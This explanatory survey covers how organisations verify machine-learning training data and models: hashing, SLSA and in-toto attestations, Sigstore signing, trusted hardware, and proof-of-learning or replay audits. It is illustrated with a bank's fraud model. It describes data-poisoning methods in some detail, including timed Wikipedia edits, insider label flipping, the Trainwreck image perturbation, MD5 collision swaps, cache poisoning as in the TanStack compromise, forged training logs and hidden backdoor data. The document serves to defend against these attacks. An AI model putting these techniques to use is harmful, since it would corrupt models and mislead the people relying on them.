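The team then estimated how often an edit would survive until the copy. For ethical reasons they made no edits, and measured how quickly moderators had reverted other people's edits over 18 months. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. For each article, they scored an edit as zero if it might have come after the copy, and otherwise as the probability that nobody would revert it before the latest possible time of the copy. With the best timing, the average score was 6.5%, so they concluded that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Across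 the other languages they examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

An attacker is unlikely to get that far, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The estimate is more useful for judging the odds of success on a few chosen articles. It may be too low for those, since an attacker can try the same article several times.

A hash can't detect this attack because Wikipedia can only hash a snapshot after making it. The reference hash therefore already covers the malicious edit, and every exact copy will match. The bank could have the same problem if it snapshots its labels at midnight on the last day of each month. The colluding investigator could mark four frauds as genuine at 23:50 and restore the correct labels at 00:10. The live table would then look correct, but the training snapshot would permanently contain the false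 labels.

The team proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied. They calculated that, with an average review time of 2.5 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a while and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators revert from 50% to 90%. Neither defence helps much with edits that moderators don't recognise as malicious, and both are weaker for articles with little activity and languages with few moderators. The bank could catch the investigator's midnight edit by holding the snapshot for a day and comparing it with the next day's table.

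### Comparing the training copy with a clean copy

Some attackers target data that a company has already stored. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) considers a saboteur who breaks into a company's storage, downloads its training images, damages them and puts them back. The saboteur wants to make the company's model worse without anyone suspecting an attack.

Trainwreck estimates which classes of image resemble each other. For each class, it then computes one faint pattern that pushes images towards the most similar other class, and adds it to as many of the images as the attacker chooses. No pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The labels and the number of images in each class stay the same, so counting images does not detect the attack.

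When every training image carried the pattern, the accuracy of one classifier trained from scratch fell from 89.6% to 11.5% on a ten-class test, barely better than guessing, and from 68.8% to 1.6% on a 100-class test. The attack did much less damage to a large pretrained model when only its last layer learned from the poisoned images (98.0% to 96.0%, and 85.6% to 77.9%). It also had little effect when fewer than half the images carried the pattern. The saboteur can choose what share of the images to poison so that the model is disappointing but not obviously broken, and the company may then blame its settings or data quality.

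Hashing detects this easily, because even a faint pattern changes the hash of every image that carries it. Zahálka recommends keeping a canonical copy that the company knows is clean in several places with separate access rights, and comparing its hashes with those of the training copy. A perceptual hash would be a bad choice, since it ignores differences as small as a change of 8 levels.

The method needs adapting for data that a pipeline computes. The bank's feature table isn't a copy, so the bank would have to rerun the feature code on the canonical export and hash the result. That works only if the code produces identical bytes each time. A different row order or a timestamp in the file would cause a mismatch.

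### MD5 and SHA-256

Two kinds of attack on hash functions matter for integrity checks. In a collision attack, the attacker creates two different files with the same hash. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker finds a different file with the same hash as somebody else's file. Collisions are much easier to find because the attacker controls both files. For a flawless n-bit hash, finding a collision takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, while matching an existing file takes about 2ⁿ.

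MD5 produces 128-bit hashes, so finding a collision by brute force would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but known flaws in its design let an ordinary computer find one in far fewer. SHA-256 has no publicly known flaw of this kind, and brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone can make.

There is no publicly known practical way to match the MD5 hash of a file that someone else created. Zahálka's warning that a saboteur may be able to pad poisoned data until its MD5 hash matches the original's therefore overstates the danger to an existing clean dataset. The attack cited in support is a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes an ending for each so that the hashes agree. This requires control of both files.

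MD5 is still unsuitable, because attackers often supply data themselves. Suppose the contractor with permission to commit makes a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash. A colleague reviews and approves the harmless file, and DVC records its hash. The contractor then replaces the stored file with the poisoned one, and the check still passes. The same method would make split-view poisoning possible again for a dataset that relied on MD5. The attacker would put the harmless picture on a website, wait for a maintainer to index it, and then replace it with a poisoned one that has the same hash.

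On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some deployed cryptography, without naming the algorithms. Valsorda inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Soghoian collected other informed guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), which point to elliptic curves and RSA. Software uses those methods for signatures and for agreeing on secret keys, not for hashing. The US standards agency's plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), also concerns signatures and key agreement. None of this is a reason to distrust a SHA-256 reference hash, but the bank may soon have to replace the signature that protects it.

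### Hashing terabytes

A check is most useful immediately before each use of the data, but the time it takes then becomes a problem. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, a language model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that speed, roughly 330 megabytes a second, hashing a terabyte would take 50 minutes, and hashing 100 terabytes would take three and a half days.

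Common hash functions are slow on large files because they work through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. Adding processors therefore doesn't speed up the hashing of a single file. Merkle trees and ParallelHash remove this limit by letting many processors hash separate blocks at once. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (2026) announced that the US standards agency is revising the standard that includes ParallelHash. Both methods give a different result from an ordinary hash of the same file, so the bank must record the method and block size along with the reference.

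Sentry does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains or runs the model. For a model, it splits the parameters into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at a time and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Its fastest version reads the parameters directly from the GPU's memory. For GPT2-XL, this version used 54 megabytes of extra memory, while a version that first copied the whole model used 8.6 gigabytes. Across the models that Gan and Ghodsi tested, the fastest version usually ran 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, partly because modern processors have special instructions for it.

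Training data need a different method, because training programs shuffle them and often mix several sources. Sentry uses lattice hashing, which hashes each image or text separately and adds the hashes together. It treats each 64-byte hash as 32 numbers of 16 bits, adds them position by position and drops any carry. Since a sum doesn't depend on order, a shuffled dataset gives the same total. Sentry keeps a running total for each source and compares it with the source's signed total. If a source deletes a customer's record, it can update its total by subtracting that record's hash, without rehashing the rest.

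In tests with batches of 32 samples, this checking took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare a set of small images, and 5% for a set of texts. When an ordinary processor did the hashing, the figures were 41% and 76%. The image set contained 50,000 pictures and took up about 150 megabytes, so the tests don't show how the system would perform on terabytes. Reading the data would probably be the bottleneck at that scale, as it already took up to 84% of the time.

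An attacker could search many altered samples for a combination whose hashes add up to the original total, an approach that doesn't work against an ordinary hash. Gan and Ghodsi measured speed and memory use, but not how hard this forgery would be with a 64-byte total.

### Changes after the check

Suppose the bank verifies its feature table at 09:00 and starts training at 10:00. An employee who replaces the file at 09:30 evades the check, even though the reference was sound and the comparison correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The bank can close this gap by having the training program read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and train on the same bytes. If the program hashes the file and then opens it again for training, somebody can still swap the file in between.

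Caches create a longer gap between checking the data and using it. To save time, a training program may convert the verified table to a faster format and keep the converted copy on the training machine. Next week's run then reads the cached copy, but the check still passes because it covers only the original table. The bank needs a separate reference hash for the cached copy, taken when the program writes it. NSA similarly advises that if a pipeline keeps a resized, cropped or flipped picture, it should store the picture as a new entry and document the change.

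Training usually makes many passes over the data. If the program rereads the data from disk on each pass, a check during the first pass doesn't verify the data read in later passes.

Sentry narrows these gaps by hashing data when they reach the GPU, so it can detect tampering in storage, in transit or in any cache along the way. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the checking is secure, so they don't cover an attacker who can write to the GPU's memory. Resizing, rotation and cropping happen after the hash, so Sentry would not detect a malicious change to that code.

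Another drawback of the running total is that it is complete only after the last batch, when the model has already learned from all the earlier ones. If the total doesn't match, the bank knows that something in the dataset changed but not which row, and it has to discard the training run. A Merkle tree would let it reject a bad row before training on it, but requires extra hashing for every row. With Sentry's method, the bank should at least block the model's release until the totals for every pass have matched.

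## Provenance records and what a signature proves

The bank cannot tell from a matching hash which export its feature table came from or which version of the feature code produced it. It can record this provenance in several ways, and an insider could falsify some of these records much more easily than others.

Many data platforms keep a lineage log. When a job finishes, the software adds an entry recording, for example, that job 4182 read the cleaned table and wrote the feature table. An analyst can use the log to trace a fault, but anyone with write access can change an entry or add one for a job that never ran. In a dataset description, sometimes called a datasheet, the people who made a dataset explain how they collected it and what it is suitable for. The description can include facts that no log would, for example that investigators check only a few alerts a day, but it rarely identifies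 the exact bytes it describes.

An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about how a pipeline produced an artifact. It contains the artifact's hash, which ties it to one particular file, and any later edit to the attestation invalidates the signature. A signed statement can still be false. If a bug causes the bank's pipeline software to record the wrong export, the software will still sign the record.

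Fisa (2026) applied this distinction in Caleta, a program that runs language models on a local computer. Before it starts a model, Caleta compares the file's size and SHA-256 hash with a manifest. It labels the result "integrity_only" because the comparison does not establish who wrote the manifest. Caleta can also write a record of each run, but Fisa does not call these records attestations because they are unsigned and come from the program whose behaviour they describe. If Caleta signed them, later edits would be detectable, but a reader would still have to trust Caleta to report its own behaviour accurately.

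### An attestation for the feature table

Suppose the bank's pipeline service computes a feature table overnight and signs an attestation for it. In the usual format, the in-toto project defines the outer statement, which identifies the artifact. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, defines the description of the run that produced the artifact. SLSA's designers had software packages in mind and call the run a build, but the format also suits a job that turns a cleaned table and a script into a feature table. The values below are invented.

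| Field | Value for the feature table | What the bank can look up there |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "features-june", SHA-256 hash 9f3c… | The file that the attestation covers |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | The format of the remaining fields |
| Build type | Nightly feature job | The procedure |
| External parameters | Code repository, branch "main", transactions from 1 March to 31 May | The request that started the job |
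| Resolved dependencies | Git commit 7be2… of the feature code, SHA-256 hash 41d0… of the cleaned table | The exact program and input data |
| Builder identity | The bank's pipeline service | The party that ran the job and wrote the record |
| Run details | Run 4182, 1 June, 02:00 to 02:41 | The matching log files |
| Signature | In an envelope around the statement | Whether anyone has altered the fields above |

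To check the attestation, software hashes the feature table and compares the result with the subject. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, only the hash has to match, and the name is optional. An employee could therefore rename March's table "features-june", and March's attestation would still be valid for it. The bank would notice only if it also checked the dates or the input hashes. A subject may list hashes from several functions, and a match on any one is enough. If an attestation listed MD5 beside SHA-256, a checker that accepted either would be only as safe as MD5.

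The external parameters identify the feature code by branch, and the dependencies record the commit that the branch pointed to when the job ran, since a branch can later point to a different commit. SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because somebody outside the platform chose them. An insider could start the job with a date range that leaves out the month of a certain merchant's frauds. The platform would accurately record and sign that range, and the bank would catch the omission only by comparing the range with the one it expected.

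The list of inputs may be incomplete. Even at the highest level SLSA currently defines, platforms need only make their best effort to list everything a job used. If the feature script downloads a list of merchant categories while it runs, the platform may not record it. An analyst who later traces a bad merchant list would overlook this table.

The accuracy of all these fields depends on the builder. The builder's identity represents everything and everyone the bank must trust to run and record the job faithfully, including the hardware and the staff who operate the service. Trusted execution environments, as in the research system Atlas, are meant to reduce that dependence. SLSA also requires checkers to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so that nobody can use the test server's key to sign for the production pipeline.

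### How in-toto links the steps

An attestation usually covers one step, so software traces an artifact's history by matching hashes between attestations. The cleaning job's attestation lists the export's hash as an input and the cleaned table's hash, 41d0…, as its subject. The feature job's attestation lists 41d0… as an input, and the training job's attestation extends the chain to the model file. If someone edits the cleaned table between the cleaning and feature jobs, the feature job records an input hash that doesn't match the one in the cleaning job's attestation.

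Matching hashes would not reveal a skipped step. An employee could feed the raw export straight to the feature code, without running the script that removes malformed rows, and every existing attestation would still be valid. To prevent this, the pipeline's owner signs an in-toto layout in advance. The layout lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and how the outputs of one step must match the inputs of the next. A checker rejects the model if a required step has no attestation from an authorised key. With a separate key for each step, a data scientist who may sign for training can't also sign for cleaning. In-toto's maintainers wrote on the SLSA blog that some people who knew in-toto only as a file format were surprised that it also defines verification.

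### What the SLSA levels grade

SLSA grades how hard it is to falsify a provenance record. The requirements in this table come from SLSA's *Build*, and the last column applies them to the bank.

| Level | Requirement | Who could still falsify the feature table's record |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Anyone |
| Build L1 | The platform generates provenance, possibly unsigned | Anyone who can edit the record |
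| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Someone whose code runs inside the job, or in another job that can influence it |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates runs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the job's own steps | Someone who controls the platform or finds a serious flaw in it |

L1 is still useful against mistakes, such as running the feature code from a commit that never reached the main repository. The gap between L2 and L3 matters more for security because, at L2, code in the open-source packages that the feature script imports may be able to reach the credentials used to sign the attestation.

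A high SLSA level is not evidence of good code or data. Under SLSA, an artifact's level is also independent of the levels of its dependencies, so the bank could produce an L3 feature table from a cleaned table that someone sent by email. Version 1.2 of the specification added a Source Track, which covers how an organisation reviews and protects changes to source code. The bank could use it for the feature script, but the specification has no comparable track for the people who enter fraud labels.

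### Short-lived keys and a public log

Signers have traditionally kept the same private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign files until somebody notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. In the process that Sigstore documents:

1. The signing program creates a pair of keys in memory.
2. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the signer's identity. An automated job can get a token from the platform that runs it.
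3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that binds this identity to the public key. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the file's hash and sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to a public log called Rekor, which adds a timestamp.
5. The program destroys the private key.

To verify the file later, a checker tests the signature against the public key in the certificate and uses the log's timestamp to confirm that the signature dates from those 10 minutes. The checker must also compare the identity in the certificate with the expected one. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid signature on any file, so a valid signature alone is almost no evidence that the payment processor sent the bank's export.

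Rekor is a transparency log, a public record that lets the operator add entries but lets nobody remove one without being detected. Like the IETF's certificate logs, it uses a Merkle tree, and the operator periodically signs the root. Fulcio publishes every certificate it issues in a similar log, and checkers are supposed to reject any certificate missing from it. So if an attacker breaks into an engineer's account and signs a poisoned model, they leave a public trace that the engineer can find.

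Sigstore's *Security model* says that users are responsible for watching for certificates in their own names, and that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no outsider monitors the logs. It also says that the log's operator could falsify times much more easily over a short period than over a long one.

A bank may not want to publish when it trains its models and which employees sign them. It can run its own Sigstore servers, but then only its own staff can monitor the log, and the log's administrator may be one of the insiders the log is meant to expose.

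### Signed datasets, models and ingredient lists

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft, 2021) describes VAMP, a machine-learning adaptation of a system for authenticating photographs, audio and video. The creator of a dataset makes a manifest containing hashes of the data and labels, signs it, and either embeds it in the dataset or uploads it to a database. A tamper-evident ledger records each uploaded manifest. The people training a model do the same for their software, check every hash before training, and make a manifest for the finished model. For large datasets, VAMP can hash fixed-length chunks separately, so a program can check the data as they stream in.

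The VAMP paper argues for hashing on the grounds that statistical tests for poisoned data produce both false alarms and misses. That criticism is fair, but hashing addresses a different problem. VAMP detects changes made after the creator signed the manifest, not poison that the creator collected unknowingly, so "preventing" in the paper's title is an overstatement.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard records the origin and editing of media files, took up a similar approach for datasets and models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites the VAMP paper and describes signed manifests that list the ingredients of a dataset or model with their hashes. The ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The manifest for a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) lists the previous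 checkpoint and the training data, so a user can trace several releases of a model back to a shared ancestor.

C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset. These would help the bank detect an employee who moves difficult fraud cases out of the test set after the split. They would not show that the original split was fair, which requires a statistical comparison of the parts. The guidance goes too far in describing the predictions of a model trained on C2PA-protected data and software as "secure". One of its sample manifests uses SHA-1, which a developer should not copy.

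Model signing has moved furthest into practice. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for it in April 2025. The tool works with models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). It can use Sigstore, and the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to supply the signer's expected identity, which guards against accepting a stranger's valid signature. *From Model to Trust* (2025), a talk at the scientific-computing conference SciPy, extended the method to datasets and other associated files.

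The clearest example of adoption is the chip maker NVIDIA, which has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF (2025) credited contributors at Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and other companies, but contributing to a signing project does not mean that a company signs its own models. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025, with the longer-term aim of tamper-proof records about models. None of this shows how many users verify a signature before loading a model. Carlini and colleagues found that most download scripts for two face datasets ignored the published hashes, which gives some reason to doubt that many do.

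A signature on a released model proves that the publisher released these files. It does not protect against an employee who corrupts the model before release. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. The signed record in their system, Sentry, can include a separate hash for each layer of a model. If a supplier claims to have fine-tuned only the last layer, an auditor can confirm that the hashes of the other layers still match the original.

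An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a model, such as datasets, base models and software libraries. It extends the software bill of materials, which the US government requires from its software suppliers. The bank could search these lists, as well as its training records, for models that used a poisoned dataset. Recent versions of the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets.

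A list can be wrong or out of date, and an attacker can edit an unsigned one. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so someone who swaps a file can also change its recorded checksum. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own specification to the hygiene rules that make the label credible. The bank could make its list more credible by generating it from its attestations instead of asking staff to fill it in.

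### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. The packages carried valid SLSA provenance, yet they stole passwords and keys from the computers of people who installed them. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, said the attack reached its systems the same day, but outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

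TanStack's *Postmortem* describes an attacker who proposed a change from an outside account. An automated job ran the proposed code with more access than it should have had, and the code left altered files in a cache that the project's release job also used. When a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate change eight hours later, the release job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code, which used the job's temporary identity token to publish the packages. Nobody stole a long-lived publishing key, and the token's short lifetime gave no protection because the attacker used it within minutes.

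The attestations correctly named the builder (a machine hosted by GitHub), the TanStack repository, and the release workflow on the main branch. A user who compared these with the expected values would have found no discrepancy. TanStack's maintainers had not meant to release the packages, though many users would conclude from the attestations that they had. The project's tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, and the attacker's code published the packages from inside the same run.

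Several reports also wrongly described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but that the built-in provenance of npm, the registry that distributes the packages, reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids builds from planting files in each other's caches and build steps from reaching the signing credentials. A platform that met those requirements would have blocked this route of attack.

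The reply is correct, but the mistake is easy to make because SLSA's provenance format has no field for the level, so users have to work it out from the builder's identity. Reaching L3 also changes whom developers have to trust. On GitHub, they currently reach it by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they depend on whoever controls that workflow. SLSA's maintainers also accept that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that passes every check.

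They suggested watching for packages that appear during failed runs, since both runs that published the malware failed. That alert would have worked here, but only because the attacker's code broke the tests, which TanStack considered lucky. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, about half an hour after the first packages appeared, according to its timeline. It also regretted that nobody reviews individual releases once a project has set up this kind of publishing.

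Independent rebuilding is a stronger defence. Another party builds the package from the same source on separate machines, and a difference between the two results exposes the tampering. SLSA's maintainers note that the rebuilder does not share the original build's cache, so a poisoned cache does not affect the rebuild.

The bank's feature job could fail in the same way as TanStack's release job. Suppose it loads partly computed features from a cache to save time, and any contractor can start a test job that can write to that cache. A contractor could then lower the cached risk scores of a few terminals. The attestation for the next feature table would still name the correct script, cleaned table and pipeline service, and its signature would be valid. If the code normally produces identical bytes on every run, rerunning the job on a separate machine with an empty cache would reveal the change,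 because the new table would have a different hash.

### How long a signature lasts

Sigstore's certificates expire after 10 minutes, but the bank may need to check a signature years later, for example when an auditor asks which data went into a model from 2026. By then, someone may have a quantum computer large enough to work out a private key from its public key for RSA and elliptic curves, the methods behind most signatures today. A forger could then create an attestation that appears to date from 2026 but lists false training data.

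A transparency log limits the damage because the forger would also have to insert the false attestation among the entries for 2026, which would change the Merkle root. Anyone who kept a root from that period could detect the change, since the check relies on hashes, not signatures. The bank should keep its own copies of the roots because a forger might also be able to fake the log operator's signature on a replacement root.

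In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies advised organisations to adopt quantum-resistant signatures for their training datasets. The main drawback of these signatures is their size. A signature under the US standard ML-DSA takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Signing ten million transactions one by one would add at least 24 gigabytes, but the bank can sign a single Merkle root for the whole table instead.

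To follow the agencies' advice, the bank can start by listing which algorithm protects each attestation. For records it expects to need for years, it can add a quantum-resistant signature that covers the old attestation, its signature and the proof of its place in the log. Attestations are small, so this takes little computation or storage even when they describe terabytes of data. The bank has to add the new signatures while the old ones are still hard to forge, because re-signing a forged attestation would make it look more trustworthy.

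## Proving that a model was trained on the recorded data

Matching hashes and valid signatures on a dataset and a model do not show that the model was trained on that dataset. Suppose the bank hires a contractor to train a neural network on its feature table. The contractor secretly adds 300 purchases of 613.70, labelled genuine, to the training data and delivers the model with a signed attestation that lists only the bank's table. The attestation is false, even though every hash matches and every signature is valid.

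*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines the requirements for a proof of training data. A prover claims that training on a particular dataset produced a model's weights (its parameters). The verifier must almost always accept a true claim and almost always reject a claim that names any other dataset, whatever forgery the prover can feasibly compute. A table with one row added or left out counts as another dataset. The proof must also cover the training settings, the order of the rows and the starting weights. The starting weights matter because a contractor could start from a model that already contains a backdoor, without adding any rows to the data.

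The most direct proof is to train the model again. For a small classifier, the bank can fix the random seed, repeat the training on the same kind of machine and compare the hashes of the two models. This takes little computing power and is hard to improve on. Retraining large language models takes far too much. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that audited this way would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. The alternatives that need less computing power use special hardware, partial repetition or cryptographic proofs.

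### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that isolates a program and can sign a statement of which program ran. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has, so even an administrator of the cloud service can't read or alter the data inside. Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere confirm this before relying on the result:

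1. When the program starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this exchange for Intel and AMD processors, with a separate check that the GPU is genuine.
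4. If both are correct, the verifier can release the training data to the program.

The measurement covers only the software, so to link a dataset to a model, the isolated program must hash the data it reads and the model it writes, and sign both hashes with a key that the environment generated.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built a prototype of such a pipeline at Intel. A small program runs beside each step, hashes every input and output, and records the settings and changes to the weights. It adds an attestation from Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. The program then signs the record and submits it to a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log. Each record also contains the hash of every input's attestation, which links the record to the earlier steps. Before a step uses an input, a verification service checks the signatures and the file's reference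 hash. It then checks the hardware attestations as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

The Atlas paper reports tests on two fine-tuning jobs, one adapting BERT, a language model, and the other a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The tests used base models of about 2 billion parameters on Intel Xeon processors. Training overhead stayed under 8% in every test and came mostly from writing the records. That figure is preliminary and is weak evidence about large training runs, because attestation of GPUs and training across several machines were left to future work. The paper argues that Atlas is secure but does not test this, and the argument assumes hardware without known flaws and excludes physical attacks and side channels, which extract secrets from signs such as timing.

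GPU support has since improved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines attestations from the processor and the GPUs and encrypts the links between GPUs. The statement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that such protection did not yet work with more than one GPU is therefore out of date. That paper's broader concern about scale still seems fair, since the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips.

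Many companies also own older GPUs without this protection. For these GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model and the random numbers inside an isolated environment on the main processor, sends the heavy computation to the untrusted GPU, and checks a random sample of the GPU's results by recomputing them.

### Why repeated training gives different weights

Recomputing somebody else's training is hard because the same program and data can give different weights. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

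A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads and combines the partial results in an order that depends on the chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example whose result is 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so small differences accumulate. Training libraries offer deterministic settings, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that these work only within one GPU design.

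### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) tolerates these differences. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the rows used in each step and hashes of those rows. The verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result W′ with the next saved set W. These steps pass if the distance d(W′, W) is at most a tolerance δ.

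On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, repeating a single training step of a small image classifier gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave 0.955, almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Deterministic settings reduced that only to 0.569. The verifier therefore has to check short segments. To save time, it checks only those with the largest weight changes, on the assumption that a forger would need such changes.

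The original aim was to settle ownership disputes. Forging a training log for a stolen model was meant to take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang and colleagues defeated this by inventing a series of weights that approaches the stolen model in tiny steps, and altering the training data until rerunning each segment barely moves the weights. The gap between the recomputed and recorded weights then stays below δ in every segment.

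In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include all seven inventors of the method, found that a verifier can stop that attack by requiring frequent saves, which permit a smaller tolerance δ. They then presented attacks that need less computation and work under a wider range of settings. The method's weak points are the tolerance and the rule for choosing segments, because a forger who knows the rule can steer the verifier towards segments that don't reveal the forgery. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better theory of how training behaves.

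### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, since their prover may spend more computing power on a forgery than on the original training. Their first defence derives the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the rows, r is a random number that the trainer picks, and ∘ means joining the values end to end. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the rows. Changing one bit of one row produces an unrelated order, so a cheat can't train on one dataset and afterwards search for an innocent one that fits the same saved weights.

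Their second defence uses the fact that a model briefly does better on rows it has just seen. For a row d and weights W, they define memorisation as W's average loss on unseen rows minus its loss on d. This value should jump in the first weights saved after the model trains on d. If many listed rows show no jump, the trainer probably skipped them.

One test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and saved its weights every 1,000 steps. Checking 1% of the rows exposed invented weights and distinguished complete segments from segments with 5% of the data missing. These checks took 1.3% as much computation as the training, not counting any retraining of suspicious segments.

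Added data are harder to find because the verifier can't test rows that it doesn't know exist. When the team added program code equal to 5% of one segment, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed the addition. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the added code came to nearly 25 million. A backdoor needs far less data. The 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments totaled 420,000 tokens, which would fit into one of the run's 18,000 steps. The team didn't test an addition that small, but it could easily fall within the tolerance, and they acknowledged that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

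### Exact replay

The verifier needs no tolerance if repeating a step gives exactly the same bits. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters this way at the company Gensyn. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order and computes each random number from the seed and a position. Among other measures, it always multiplies and adds in separate operations, because some chips round once when they do both and others round twice. A step therefore gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

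Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for each training step and the weights at every hundredth step. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, and the reproducible software ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software on the same machines.

The paper goes too far in saying that the run's final hash "definitively proves" how Gensyn trained the model. The hash proves this only once people have replayed all of the roughly 85,000 steps, which is why the team wants to share the steps among many auditors. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents over 250 different steps, an auditor who replayed 100 random steps would have about a 25% chance of replaying at least one of the poisoned steps. If all the poisoned documents were in a single step, which could easily hold them, the chance would be about 0.1%. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's library, which the paper describes as proprietary.

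Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed a sampled audit for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company records a hash for every step, saves the complete training state at intervals and seals the record. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to replay, so the company can't know in advance which ones to do honestly. With N steps, k of them false, an auditor who replays s steps at random catches the company with probability

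1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. For ten steps out of 200, this gives 5% if one step is false and 41% if ten are.

In one trial, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted two false reports and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven it checked, and rejected step 35. The recorded size of that step's weight change was zero, but the size on replay was 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. In separate tests, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Deterministic arithmetic slowed the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length, and keeping the records added less than 1%. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer.

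Concentrating the checks on steps with unusual reported values cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases of altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% when the cheat skipped updates, because the reported values for those steps looked normal. These comparisons used sample sizes chosen with knowledge of the attack, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

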